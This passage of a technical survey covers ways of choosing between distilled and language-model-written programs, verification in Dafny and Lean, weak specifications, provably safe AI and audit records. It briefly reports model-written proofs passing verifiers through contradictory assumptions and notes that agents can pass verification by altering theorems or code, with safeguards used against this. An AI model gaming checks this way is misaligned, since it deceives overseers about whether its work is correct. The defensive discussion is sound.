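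| A for one minute, then B | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (1 + 20) | 9 minutes |
| Perfect selector | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 20 | 8.6 minutes |

The split closes 96 percent of the gap between B and the perfect selector without using any features. It works because A's failure to finish within one minute is strong evidence that it will be slow. SATzilla's presolvers use the same pattern.

Trying one synthesizer for t minutes before running a fallback that takes T minutes saves time on average if p × T is greater than t, where p is the share of tasks the trial solves. With a one-minute trial and a 20-minute fallback, the trial needs to solve more than 5 percent of tasks.

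It is usually faster to run the language model first. Suppose a language model agent takes 5 minutes and succeeds on 70 percent of tasks, while distillation takes 120 minutes and succeeds on 50 percent. These figures are invented, but the difference in time is plausible because MIPS trains many networks for each task. If the second method runs only when the first fails, starting with the agent takes 5 + 0.3 × 120 = 41 minutes on average, and starting with distillation takes 120 + 0.5 × 5 = 122.5 minutes. The order doesn't change which tasks get solved, provided the checker is reliable. If each method takes its full time whether or not it succeeds, the one with the higher success rate per minute should go first.

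Distillation also needs a time limit, because MIPS may spend the longest on tasks that its networks can't learn. The warnings in the table can help the user decide when to stop early. For example, if the largest network the user can train still makes errors, the user can stop before extraction.

Some coding systems already split their effort like this. *Scrouting* (2026) describes a router that tries a weak language model on each software issue and then decides whether to call a stronger one. The stronger model starts from scratch, so the weak model's attempt is wasted, just as A's first minute is wasted whenever B has to take over.

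Every split depends on recognising success. If the checker accepts a wrong program from the first method, the second method never runs.

### When no selector is needed

If both methods take little time and money and the checker is strong, the user can run both every time. In the reactive synthesis tests by Egolf and colleagues, ltlsynt took an average of 4.6 seconds on the tasks it solved, on an ordinary processor. Skipping it would usually save only seconds and could lose solutions to some of the 143 tasks that no language model solved. GPT-5 cost about 9 cents per task in its better format, so skipping it would save only that amount.

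When the second method is expensive, the user can wait until the first has failed and then decide whether to try it. The attempt is worthwhile when qV is greater than c, where q is the probability that the second method solves a task the first has failed on, V is the value of a correct program and c is the cost of the attempt. If a program is worth $1,000 and a distillation run costs $20, q needs to be above 2 percent. The user has to estimate q from similar tasks, but a rough estimate is often enough.

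When the user runs both methods, a weak checker may accept two programs that give different answers. To choose between them, the user can test the programs directly as well as consider which method has usually succeeded.

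## Choosing between finished programs

A complete checker could decide between two conflicting programs, but only with a formula for the right answer. Without that formula, the user has to rely on partial evidence, such as a few known answers, tests written by a language model, or which of several programs agree.

### Held-out examples

Correct examples that neither synthesizer has seen are the most trustworthy evidence, because they come from the task itself rather than from a model. But an example helps the user choose only if the two programs give different outputs on it. If they differ on 1 percent of inputs, there is a 61 percent chance that 50 random examples will include none of those inputs, and still a 5 percent chance that 300 will include none.

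If the source of the examples can still provide answers, it is usually more efficient to search for inputs on which the programs differ and get the right answers for only those inputs. An example is no longer held out once someone has used it to repair a program, so repeated repairs use up the held-out examples.

### Tests written by a language model

A language model can supply more tests, each with an input and an expected output, but the expected outputs may be wrong. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeT*, dealt with this by checking programs and tests against each other. The same model writes many programs and many tests, and CodeT runs every program on every test. It groups the programs that pass exactly the same tests and scores each group:

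score = number of programs in the group × number of tests they pass

In one small example, the task is to square a number. Two programs pass the same three tests, so their group scores 2 × 3 = 6. Another program passes four tests, but no other program behaves like it, so it scores 1 × 4 = 4. CodeT therefore picks a program from the pair.

On HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, CodeT raised the success rate of the strongest model tested from 47.0 to 65.8 percent. A method that ignored the generated expected outputs and chose from the largest group of programs with matching outputs reached only 55.1 percent, so the expected outputs helped even though some were wrong. CodeT relies on the assumption that incorrect programs are diverse and rarely agree by chance. This assumption can fail, as it did for the programs that all used the wrong circle in the experiment by Ron and colleagues.

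CodeT also counts every test equally. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ACES*, give more weight to tests that seem to separate correct programs from incorrect ones. They set one test aside, rank the programs by their results on the others, and calculate the AUC. This is the chance that a program that passes the test ranks above one that fails it, with ties counting as half. The weight of the test is

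weight = max(0, AUC − ½) × p(1 − p)

where p is the share of programs that pass it. For example, suppose the other tests give five programs scores of 9, 8, 6, 3 and 2. If only the programs with 9 and 6 pass the remaining test, they rank higher in five of the six possible comparisons with programs that fail. The AUC is 0.83 and the weight is 0.08. If only the two lowest-ranked programs pass, the AUC is 0 and the test gets no weight.

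A second version of ACES recalculates the weights repeatedly. The table shows the percentage of problems solved when each method chose from about 200 programs written by GPT-3.5 Turbo, using about 500 generated tests per problem. HumanEval+ has the same problems as HumanEval but stricter final tests. MBPP contains 427 basic Python problems.

| Method | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
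| Random program | 68 | 59 | 67 |
| CodeT | 78 | 68 | 72 |
| Program that passes the most tests | 80 | 70 | 69 |
| ACES, weights from the formula | 83 | 71 | 71 |
| ACES, weights recalculated | 84 | 74 | 72 |

ACES can't correct a misunderstanding that most of the tests reflect. Sun and colleagues prove that the AUC tends to identify useful tests if the other tests rank correct programs higher than incorrect ones. If they rank incorrect programs higher, the same proof implies that the formula tends to favour misleading tests.

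Tests are also less useful if the model writing them has already seen the code. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, collected faulty programs from five language models and asked the same models to write tests. Tests written from the task description in a new session detected about 25 percent of the faults, compared with about 14 percent for tests written in the session that contained the faulty code. Asking the model to reason step by step or check its own tests didn't remove the problem. The researchers had deliberately kept faults that were hard to detect, so both rates would probably be higher for ordinary errors.

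A user comparing a distilled program with a language model's program should have the model generate tests from only the description, without showing it either program. *MineValiCoder* (2026) adds a check in which the model is given only a test's input and predicts the output again. This should catch random mistakes, but a model that has misread the task may make the same wrong prediction twice.

### Grouping programs by their outputs

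Differential testing compares the outputs of several programs on the same inputs, so it doesn't need expected outputs. The hard part is finding inputs on which the programs differ.

The system in *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) finds test inputs by fuzzing, which repeatedly alters inputs and keeps those that make a program run code that earlier inputs didn't reach. It runs all the programs on these inputs, groups the programs into two clusters by behaviour, and returns the one at the centre of the larger cluster. This requires no further calls to a language model. On LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent contest problems, the system used about 4 percent as many input tokens as an earlier method. But it fuzzes only one of the programs, so it could miss a special case that appears only in another. With a distilled program and a language model's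 program, it would be safer to fuzz both.

*Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (Cho, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a solver to search for a valid input on which two programs differ. The paper's system, SEP, first removes programs that fail the examples in the problem statement. It then sorts the rest into groups by comparing each program with one representative of each group. If the solver finds no difference within a time limit, the program joins that group. SEP returns a representative of the largest group.

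One problem asks for the largest product that some of the numbers in a list can make. For the list 0, 0, −1, one program returned 0 and another returned 1, so SEP put them in different groups. The largest group contained seven of the ten programs, and all seven were correct.

The table shows the percentage of problems solved, averaged over seven models, with ten programs per problem. A perfect choice means picking a correct program whenever there is one.

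| Method | HumanEval+ | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Random program | 75.4 | 56.5 |
| The model picks its own best program | 76.1 | 56.9 |
| CodeT | 79.3 | 61.1 |
| SEP | 82.6 | 64.7 |
| Perfect choice | 87.3 | 70.4 |

SEP achieves about 60 percent of the possible gain on both benchmarks, while asking the model to judge its own programs achieves almost none. But SEP depends heavily on the given examples. Without them, it solves 4.4 percentage points fewer problems on HumanEval+ and 4.0 fewer on LiveCodeBench, which puts it slightly below CodeT. Cases where most programs in the largest group are wrong also rise from 35 to 64 on HumanEval+ and from 78 to 151 on LiveCodeBench, so even a few correct examples can keep a common mistake from being chosen.

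*S* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) compares groups of programs in pairs instead of automatically choosing the largest group. For each pair, a language model writes inputs that should make a program from one group and a program from the other produce different outputs. The system runs both programs on these inputs, and the model picks the better one after seeing the outputs. With one 32-billion-parameter model, this solved 85.7 percent of problems on a version of LiveCodeBench, compared with 75.8 percent for picking from the largest group. Some of the improvement comes from debugging the programs before comparing them, which the other method didn't do.

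Group size is a poor guide when the programs come from different synthesizers. If a user generates ten programs with a language model and one by distillation, the ten will always outnumber the distilled program, even when they all share a mistake. It is better to group each synthesizer's programs separately, then compare a representative from each.

### When the popular answer is wrong

Vallecillos-Ruiz, Hort and Moonen (2025), in *Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair*, tested several rules for choosing among programs from different models. They used ten models from five families, each with about 7 to 16 billion parameters. The models repaired Java functions from HumanEval-Java, which has 164 bugs, and Defects4J, which has 525 bugs from real projects. They also attempted 454 problems from LiveCodeBench.

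Each model wrote ten programs per problem. The researchers then reduced the combined pool to a shortlist of ten and counted a problem as solved if any program on the shortlist passed the benchmark's tests. They compared these rules:

- Consensus chooses the programs most similar to the rest of the pool.
- An equal share takes one program from each model.
- Diversity starts with the most and least typical programs, then repeatedly adds the program that differs most from those already chosen.

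The table shows the number of problems solved when CodeBLEU, a measure of similarity between pieces of code, guided the consensus and diversity rules.

| | HumanEval-Java | Defects4J | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 122 | 112 | 155 |
| Consensus | 69 | 25 | 103 |
| Equal share | 123 | 97 | 169 |
| Diversity | 127 | 164 | 160 |
| Solved by at least one model | 141 | 205 | 185 |

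On Defects4J, the ten models together solved 205 problems, 83 percent more than the best model alone. Part of this potential gain comes from having a hundred programs to choose from instead of ten. The diverse shortlist is a fairer comparison because it also has ten programs. It solved 46 percent more problems than the best model on Defects4J, but only 3 to 4 percent more on the other two benchmarks.

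Consensus did badly because the models often wrote similar programs with the same mistake. A correct repair that only one model finds differs from the rest, so consensus tends to leave it out. Ten similar programs are also little better than one, since they will probably all fail together. Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues call this the "popularity trap".

The paper reports that choosing a diverse shortlist achieved up to 95 percent of the potential. That figure is for HumanEval-Java, where the diverse shortlist from the five smaller models solved 128 of a possible 132 problems, or 97 percent. With all ten models on Defects4J, it achieved 80 percent. When only two models were combined, the diverse shortlist solved more problems than the better model alone for all 45 possible pairs on every benchmark. Taking an equal share from each model instead did worse than the better model for 17 pairs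 on Defects4J.

These results are compatible with the success of grouping programs by their outputs, because CodeBLEU compares the text and structure of code and can treat two correct programs as very different if they use different algorithms. The diversity rule also relies on the benchmark's tests to identify the correct program on its shortlist. Diversity is therefore a good way to choose which programs to send to a reviewer or a resource-intensive checker, but the user still needs one of these to make the final choice.

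### Disagreement as an estimate of error

Disagreement can also show how unreliable a set of programs is. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, define incoherence, I, as the chance that two programs drawn from the same model give different outputs on a random input. If E is the chance that one such program is wrong on a random input, then

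I ≤ 2E

Two programs can disagree on an input only if at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate is at most the sum of their error rates. For two programs from the same synthesizer, each with error rate E, that limit is 2E. If a distilled program and a language model's program disagree on 12 percent of inputs, at least one of them is wrong on at least 6 percent.

The inequality doesn't work in reverse, because programs that always agree may all be wrong. To be 95 percent confident that two programs disagree on at most 1 percent of inputs, a user needs to test them on 299 random inputs and find no disagreement. This test can't detect errors the programs share.

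Valentin and colleagues tested 16 models on HumanEval and MBPP, with ten programs per task and 1,000 inputs. Among tasks with at least one error, disagreement between programs revealed a problem in 69 percent on MBPP and 66 percent on HumanEval. There were no false alarms because each task had a single correct output for every input. If a specification allows several correct answers, as when it asks for any shortest route between two places, two correct programs can disagree.

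When all ten programs agreed on every comparison, they could still be wrong. Their average error rate in these cases was 19 percent on MBPP and 5 percent on HumanEval, compared with 30 percent and 11 percent across all tasks.

Adding programs helped much more than adding inputs. Disagreement between two programs from GPT-4o revealed errors in 40 percent of the faulty MBPP tasks. The rate rose to 72 percent with ten programs and 81 percent with fifty. Increasing the number of inputs from 100 to 10,000 raised the rate only from 68 to 74 percent. The missed errors therefore seem to come mainly from programs that share mistakes, which is a reason to add a program from a different kind of synthesizer.

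### What agreement between two programs is worth

Suppose each of two synthesizers returns a wrong program on a share p of tasks, and the phi coefficient between their failures is φ. The share of tasks on which both are wrong is

b = p² + φp(1 − p)

Let s be the chance that two wrong programs always give the same outputs, and assume that testing finds any difference between the programs. Both programs are correct on a share 1 − 2p + b of tasks, so the chance that an agreed program is wrong is

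sb / (1 − 2p + b + sb)

If each synthesizer is wrong on 10 percent of tasks and the failures are independent, both are right on 81 percent of tasks and both are wrong on 1 percent. If wrong programs always agree, an agreed program is wrong in 1 case out of 82, or 1.2 percent of the time. If φ is instead 0.33, as it is for GPT-5 and the symbolic tool PolySemist on protocol tasks, both synthesizers are wrong on about 4 percent of tasks, and an agreed program is wrong 4.5 percent of the time.

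These figures fall if wrong programs rarely agree:

| Chance that two wrong programs agree | Independent failures | φ = 0.33 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.2% | 4.5% |
| 50% | 0.6% | 2.3% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 0.5% |

Two unrelated mistakes in an adder will rarely produce the same wrong sums. But if both synthesizers get the rule for the eleventh bit wrong, their programs can produce the same wrong sums. A common cause of error can therefore raise both φ and s. When programs have only two possible outputs, such as yes and no, two wrong answers to the same question always match.

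The failures of two language models' programs can overlap much more. In the study by Nogueira and colleagues, φ was roughly 0.68 on the ordinary tests. With that φ and an error rate of 10 percent for each program, an answer the two agree on could be wrong up to 7.6 percent of the time, so agreement would add little assurance.

When two programs disagree, at least one is wrong, but a majority vote can't settle which. Suppose each synthesizer is right on 90 percent of tasks, their failures are independent, and wrong programs always agree with each other. The programs then conflict on 18 percent of tasks, and each is right in half of those cases. Picking one at random would be right on 81 + 9 = 90 percent of tasks, the same as using either synthesizer alone. Siding with the more reliable synthesizer in every conflict gives the same result as never running the other one. To gain from a conflict,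 the user needs new evidence or has to abstain.

If the user returns a program only when the two methods agree, 820 of 1,000 tasks get a program and 180 go to a person. Ten of the 820 programs are wrong. If the methods' errors are correlated (φ = 0.33), 879 tasks get a program, but about 40 of those programs are wrong. More frequent agreement can therefore be a sign of shared mistakes.

### Tracing a disagreement to its cause

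A distilled program has an advantage in these conflicts because the network it came from is still available. The procedure proposed below uses that network to trace the cause of a disagreement. No published study tests the procedure as a whole.

1. Find an input on which the distilled program and the language model's program differ, by trying random inputs and edge cases, fuzzing both programs or using a solver. Confirm that the specification allows this input, and simplify it if possible.
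2. Run the network on the same input and compare its output with those of the two programs.
3. Find the right output from a source that doesn't depend on any of them, such as the old program, a new measurement or the person who owns the specification.
4. Correct whatever was wrong, add the input to the examples, and search for another difference.

The network's output narrows down the cause as follows, assuming that each input has one right output:

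| The network agrees with | What this means |
|---|---|
| Only the language model's program | Extraction changed what the network does |
| Only the distilled program | Extraction worked for this input, so the cause lies in training, the language model's program or the specification |
| Neither program | Extraction changed what the network does, and at least two of the three outputs are wrong |

A majority vote would be a mistake here, because the network and the program distilled from it count as one source of evidence when they agree. Extraction is supposed to copy the network, so a difference between them proves only that the copy is imperfect. The distilled program may even be the correct one, since rounding the weights can remove small training errors.

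For example, the network trained on an old date program's outputs and the program distilled from it might both accept 29 February 1900, while the language model's program rejects it. Extraction then isn't the cause of the disagreement. If the old program rejects the date, the network learned the wrong rule and needs better training data. If the old program accepts it, the network learned correctly, but the training data conflicts with the real calendar. The owner then has to decide whether the new program should reproduce the old behaviour or correct it.

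Published systems have tested some parts of this procedure. Cho and colleagues search for inputs that separate two programs, and Li and colleagues use such inputs to choose between programs. But their final judge is a language model, which could misunderstand the task in the same way as the language model that wrote one of the programs. Konstantinou and colleagues' results suggest asking the judge for the expected output from the description alone, before showing it the programs or their outputs. Even then, its answer is weaker evidence than a real example.

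### When to abstain

Abstaining is the right choice if nobody can establish the correct output, or if the data conflicts with the description and nobody has the authority to decide between them. It also makes sense when each repair leads to another disagreement, because that suggests many more errors remain.

Instead of abandoning the whole task, the user can sometimes run both side by side and send a person only the inputs for which the programs' outputs differ. This works if both programs take little compute and either the person can respond in time or the system has a safe default.

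Agreement may also be too weak a reason to return a program. A human review is worthwhile when wC is greater than h, where w is the chance that an agreed program is wrong, C is the cost of using a wrong program and h is the cost of a reliable review. If a wrong program costs $10,000 and a review costs $200, the threshold for w is 2 percent. An agreed program with a 1.2 percent chance of being wrong could be used without review, but one with a 4.5 percent chance should go to a reviewer. The user will rarely know φ or s precisely, so it is safer to assume that wrong programs always agree and to try several plausible values of φ. If any of those values puts w above the threshold, the program needs a review or stronger evidence.

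## Proof and review of the chosen program

Tests and comparisons can miss errors unless they cover every input. Formal verification rules out these errors by proving mathematically that a program meets its specification on every valid input. The binary adder that MIPS extracted from a recurrent network has such a proof, which is short enough to follow.

### Proving the adder

Michaud and colleagues wrote the proof in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The programmer states what must be true of a piece of code's inputs and what should then be true of its outputs. Dafny turns the code and these conditions into logical formulas, and a solver tries to prove them automatically.

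The adder's specification requires two lists of exactly ten bits. It ensures that the output is what you get by converting both lists to ten-bit numbers, adding them with Dafny's built-in addition and converting the sum back to a list. Dafny's ten-bit addition wraps around at 1,024, so the specification matches the formula that uses "mod 1024" to drop the eleventh bit.

A solver can't follow a loop without help, so the programmer supplies a loop invariant. This is a statement that is true before the loop starts and stays true after every pass. The adder's invariant has two main parts:

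- Each finished output bit is the exclusive or of the two input bits in its column and the carry from the column before.
- The current carry is 1 if the last finished column had at least one input bit equal to 1, unless its input bits differed and its output bit was 1.

The second part is correct, though it looks odd. If the two input bits are equal, the outgoing carry has the same value as them. If they differ, the output bit is the opposite of the incoming carry. The outgoing carry equals the incoming one in this case, so it is also the opposite of the output bit.

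Dafny checks that the invariant holds at the start, when the carry is 0, and that each pass through the loop preserves it. It then checks that the invariant implies the specification once all ten columns are finished.

The Dafny code accepts only ten-bit lists, although the journal version of *Opening the AI Black Box* describes the proof as covering "any binary numbers". A computer could test all 1,048,576 pairs of ten-bit lists, so the proof is more useful as a demonstration than as extra assurance. Two 64-bit numbers have about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible pairs, which is far too many to test.

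A different invariant would work for lists of any length n, if the loop ran n times. Let S and T be the values of the first i bits of the two inputs, R the value of the first i output bits, and c the carry. The invariant is

R + 2ⁱc = S + T

At the start, every term is zero. In the next column, the input bits s and t, the output bit r and the new carry c′ satisfy r + 2c′ = s + t + c. Multiplying this equation by 2ⁱ and adding it to the invariant gives

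(R + 2ⁱr) + 2ⁱ⁺¹c′ = (S + 2ⁱs) + (T + 2ⁱt)

which is the same invariant for i + 1 columns. After n columns, dropping the last carry leaves the sum modulo 2ⁿ. Proofs of any length already exist for other distilled adders, since those that GPT-6 Astra wrote for Papazov and colleagues have no length limit.

For the MIPS proof, people translated the Python program into Dafny and wrote the specification, the invariant and several helper functions. Only the final check was automatic. The proof applies to the Dafny translation, so the Python program could still be wrong if the translation contains a mistake. Running both versions on the same inputs would be an easy way to look for one.

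### What a proof leaves to trust

A verifier needs only the program, the specification and the proof, so its result for an adder is the same whether the code came from a neural network, a language model or a student. A valid proof shows that the program meets its specification, regardless of the synthesizer's record or any correlation between two synthesizers' failures.

A user still has to trust the checker. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, that made a tiny bogus proof of the theorem look valid. The bug has since been fixed. The final judge of a Lean proof is a small program called a kernel, and Lean's presentation slides (2026) list several independent kernels. Checking a proof with more than one kernel protects against a bug in any one of them, but not against faults elsewhere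 in the system.

A proved program also depends on the software that runs it. The same slides describe how an AI converted zlib, a widely used compression library, to Lean and proved that decompressing compressed data returns the original. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports testing the converted library with altered inputs. In 105 million runs, the tests found no memory errors in the library's own code. They did find two bugs outside what the proofs cover, including a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the support software that compiled Lean programs rely on.

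Proving that a program meets its specification does not correct errors in the specification. If the specification counts every year divisible by four as a leap year, a program proved to meet it will accept the invalid date 29 February 1900. If a language model writes both the specification and the program, it can put the same misreading into both, and the proof will still succeed.

### Specifications that are too weak

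A specification can also be true of the right program without ruling out wrong ones. For example, a compressor and decompressor that both left every file unchanged would satisfy the zlib theorem. It therefore matters that the Lean version also passed zlib's test suite.

In *DafnyCert*, Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026) call a specification strong if it allows exactly one output for every valid input, and weak if it allows more than one for some input. They prove that a specification is weak with two programs that both meet it but give different outputs on the same input.

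A user with two synthesizers may get such a proof without extra work. Suppose the specification for the adder says only that the first ten output bits must give the sum modulo 1,024. A distilled program that drops the eleventh bit and a language model's program that appends it would both pass verification. Running both on 1,023 + 1 would give different outputs, showing that the specification doesn't determine the eleventh bit.

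When there is only one program, the DafnyCert tool makes small changes to it and looks for a changed version that still passes. One program in the data calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder, but its specification requires only that the answer isn't negative, so a version that always returns 0 also passes. For a ladder with one rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original program returns 462.

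To prove that a specification is strong, the tool writes a short method that calls the program twice on the same input, then uses Dafny to try to prove that the outputs are equal. Dafny verifies calls using only the program's stated conditions and ignores the code inside, so the proof can succeed only if those conditions determine the output. The tool automatically determined whether the specification was strong in 91 percent of 3,910 cases.

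This problem also affects real systems. Silva and colleagues report that IronFleet, a verified distributed system, still passed verification after researchers disabled its handling of duplicate requests.

A weak specification isn't always a mistake, however. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) specifies binary addition for lists of any length by requiring the value of the output to equal the sum. This allows both 0,1 and 0,1,0 as answers to 1 + 1, since a zero in the highest place doesn't change the value. The MIPS adder would fail this specification because it drops the last carry. A strong specification can still be wrong, since the one output it allows may not be the one the user wants.

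### Language models that write verified code

Writing proofs by hand used to be most of the work of verification. Bursuc and colleagues measured how well language models could do this work in Dafny, Lean and Verus (a verifier for Rust). Each model received a specification and had to write both the code and the proof, usually with five attempts.

*AlgoVeri* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test of 77 textbook algorithms, with matching specifications in all three languages. The models could revise each answer up to 15 times, or 8 for GPT-5.3 Codex. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved in each study.

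| | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bursuc and colleagues: best single model | 68 | 31 | 18 |
| Bursuc and colleagues: at least one of nine models | 82 | 44 | 27 |
| Zhao and colleagues: Gemini 3 Flash, passed the verifier | 56 | 26 | 9 |
| Zhao and colleagues: Gemini 3 Flash, also used the requested algorithm | 40 | 25 | 8 |
| Zhao and colleagues: GPT-5.3 Codex, also used the requested algorithm | 43 | 12 | 12 |

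Some programs passed the verifier without doing what the task required. A few included a contradictory assumption, which let the verifier prove anything. Others used a simpler algorithm that met the same specification. The specification didn't cover speed, so a slow algorithm could pass.

By October 2026, proofs for small programs had become cheap. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 the code and specifications for 1,007 programming-contest problems. The model proved all 1,325 theorems in Lean in about 35 hours, at a median cost of $1.20 each. The smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5, at its lowest effort setting, proved the 50 theorems that had taken Opus 5.5 the longest.

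Earlier in the year, GPT-5.5 had produced a valid Verus proof for only 14 percent of VeriContest problems. It had one attempt at each, while the Lean agents could run Lean freely and submit each proof up to 40 times. When Serbanuta and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 ten attempts in Verus, it solved 49 of the 50 problems with the longest published proofs, including 18 on its first attempt. Opus 5.5 may have seen those published proofs in training, but no Lean proofs of the theorems existed before this work.

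The same benchmark suggests that specifications are now harder for language models to write than code. With one attempt at each task, GPT-5.5 wrote correct code from a description for 92 percent of problems, but an acceptable specification for only 48 percent. More attempts or a newer model would probably raise the second figure.

Larger projects are also harder. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to write code and proofs for 43 multi-module repositories. The best agent, which used GPT-5.5, met 87 percent of the individual specifications but completed only 27 repositories. The remaining specifications often depended on system-wide properties that the agents failed to identify. These tests predate Opus 5.5 and GPT-6, so current agents may do better.

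These advances also make distilled programs easier to verify. A distiller can supply the program, a language model can write the proof, and a proof checker can check it. The language model's tendencies may affect whether it finds a proof, but an invalid proof will pass only if the checker has a bug.

### Reading distilled code and model-written code

A proven program still needs a reviewer, because someone has to decide whether the specification is right and be able to maintain the program. What the reviewer has to read depends on which of the two methods produced the program.

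Distilled code can be very short, but its variable names mean nothing and its constants often have no explanation. One MIPS program predicts the position of an object from the force on it at each step. Tidied slightly, it reads:

```python
def f(s):
    a, b = 82, 393
    ys = []
    for x in s:
        a, b = a - x, -a + b + 82
        ys.append(-a + b - 311)
    return ys
```

The numbers 82, 393 and 311 have no physical meaning. If v = 82 − a and p = b − 393, both v and p start at zero. Each pass adds x to v and the old value of v to p, and the output is p + v. So v is the velocity, and p is the position at the previous step. A reviewer can now rewrite the program:

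```python
def position(forces):
    velocity = 0
    place = 0
    result = []
    for force in forces:
        velocity += force
        place += velocity
        result.append(place)
    return result
```

The substitution proves that the two programs always give the same outputs, but it can't prove that the inputs are forces. A language model could propose the new names, but a reviewer should treat them as guesses, because Opus 5.5 mislabelled outputs in Ahmed's tests.

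Code from a language model usually comes with readable names and comments, which make it quicker to follow. But neither tests nor proofs check ordinary comments. If a comment says that the adder keeps the final carry but the code drops it, the program can pass every check while the comment misleads the next person to edit the code. Reviewers can guard against this by reading the code without its comments first and then comparing the two. With distilled code, they can instead compare the program with its network, although this checks only the extraction.

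Studies of specifications show how easily reviewers miss faults. In one benchmark that Silva and colleagues examined, people had marked 185 specifications as strong, but 19 of them (10 percent) allowed more than one output. In another, a language model had written specifications that were meant to be strong, but 70 percent of those in files with a single method were weak. Some tasks may accept several answers, so some of these cases may not be errors.

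Ye and colleagues manually reviewed every specification in their benchmark and still missed several errors. They found these errors by letting agents submit a proof that a specification was impossible to meet or that the reference code was wrong. Language models also miss many faults in programs, as Konstantinou and colleagues found with tests the models wrote.

None of these studies covers distilled code. Researchers could put the same faults into a distilled program and a language model's program, then measure how many faults reviewers find in each and how long they take. Short code might help reviewers, but unexplained constants might cancel out that advantage.

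### The case for provably safe systems

Some researchers want to turn learned behaviour into verified code to make AI safe, an aim that goes well beyond small programs. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that people should build powerful AI that provably meets human requirements. They say this is the only path that guarantees safe and controlled artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities or better.

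Tegmark also worked on MIPS, a small step in this direction. Neural networks are good at learning how to do tasks, but their weights are hard to verify. If a tool can extract what a network learned as ordinary code, people can prove that the code is safe and run it instead of the network. Tegmark and Omohundro also propose that AI systems nobody can interpret should have to supply safety proofs for the actions they recommend. A proof checker could then verify each proof without anyone having to understand the system.

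The most obvious objection to proof is scale. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubts that anyone could prove an AGI would stay close to its original goal, except for an imaginary design that needs infeasible computing power. Extraction faces the same problem, since it has worked only on small networks. In *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, de Moura (2026) points out that AI agents built a 100,000-line C compiler in two weeks, but no one was formally verifying it.

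The main reply is that AI can write the proofs. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) argues that AI agents have made formal methods practical, and the VeriContest results support this for small programs. Requiring a proof for each action also removes the need to verify the whole network. But making proofs easier to produce doesn't make it easier to extract a program from a large network, and a system may be unable to prove that a useful action is safe.

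Writing the specification is a more fundamental problem. An adder can be specified with a one-line formula, but nobody has a formula for "treat people well". Tegmark and Omohundro propose guardrails that limit which actions a system can take, which are easier to specify than everything the system should do. But a guardrail is meant to allow many behaviours, so testing whether a specification allows only one output can't show whether the guardrail fails to rule out a dangerous one.

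A proof about a machine also depends on a model of its physical surroundings. Goertzel warns that a revision of physics could make such a proof irrelevant, but more ordinary errors are likelier. For example, a proof that a car sends the right braking command doesn't establish that the road is dry. Tegmark and Omohundro reply that formal systems can precisely model physical and social behaviour as well as digital behaviour. That is plausible for a simple machine in a controlled setting, but much less so for people or institutions. A more modest approach is to state each physical assumption and have the system switch to a safe mode when a sensor shows that one no longer holds.

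The argument is therefore strongest for software whose correct behaviour people can write down in full, because proof can already replace trust in the synthesizer there. Nobody has shown how to obtain the necessary specifications or models for AI systems that act freely in the world.

### What to keep in an audit record

A later reviewer needs enough information to repeat the decision without relying on the people or models that made it. The table shows a proposed record for a system that uses distillation and a language model, with invented entries for the ten-bit adder.

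| Part of the record | What to keep | Example for the adder |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The original request, the formal version, any assumptions and who approved them | "Add two ten-bit numbers"; the formula with mod 1024; the owner's decision to drop the eleventh bit |
| Distilled candidate | The code, network weights, training data, random seed and extraction settings | The MIPS program before and after renaming its variables |
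| Language model's candidate | The code, model version, prompt, tools and number of attempts | A program that returned eleven bits |
| Disagreements | The input, both outputs, the network's output, the right answer and its source | On 1,023 + 1, one program returned ten zeros and the other added a final 1 |
| Reason for the choice | The evidence for the chosen program and the reason for rejecting the other | The distilled program matched the owner's decision |
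| Proof or tests | The files, software versions, commands, results and anything left unproved | The Dafny proof, plus a test of the Python program on all 1,048,576 pairs |

If the user abstains, the record should contain the same evidence, an explanation of what was missing, and the examples the user used for repairs.

The proof entry needs strict rules, since an agent can make verification succeed by changing the theorem or the code. Serbanuta and colleagues let their agents fill in only the proof. The theorem and the code must match the originals byte for byte, and the proof may use only Lean's three standard axioms. They then check every proof again in a clean copy of the project. Silva and colleagues apply similar rules in Dafny and reject any proof that relies on an unproved assumption.

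A proof check can be part of every later release. If someone changes the program, the old proof no longer covers it, and the verifier has to check the new version. If someone changes the specification, its owner has to approve it again, because the verifier can't check whether it still describes what people want.
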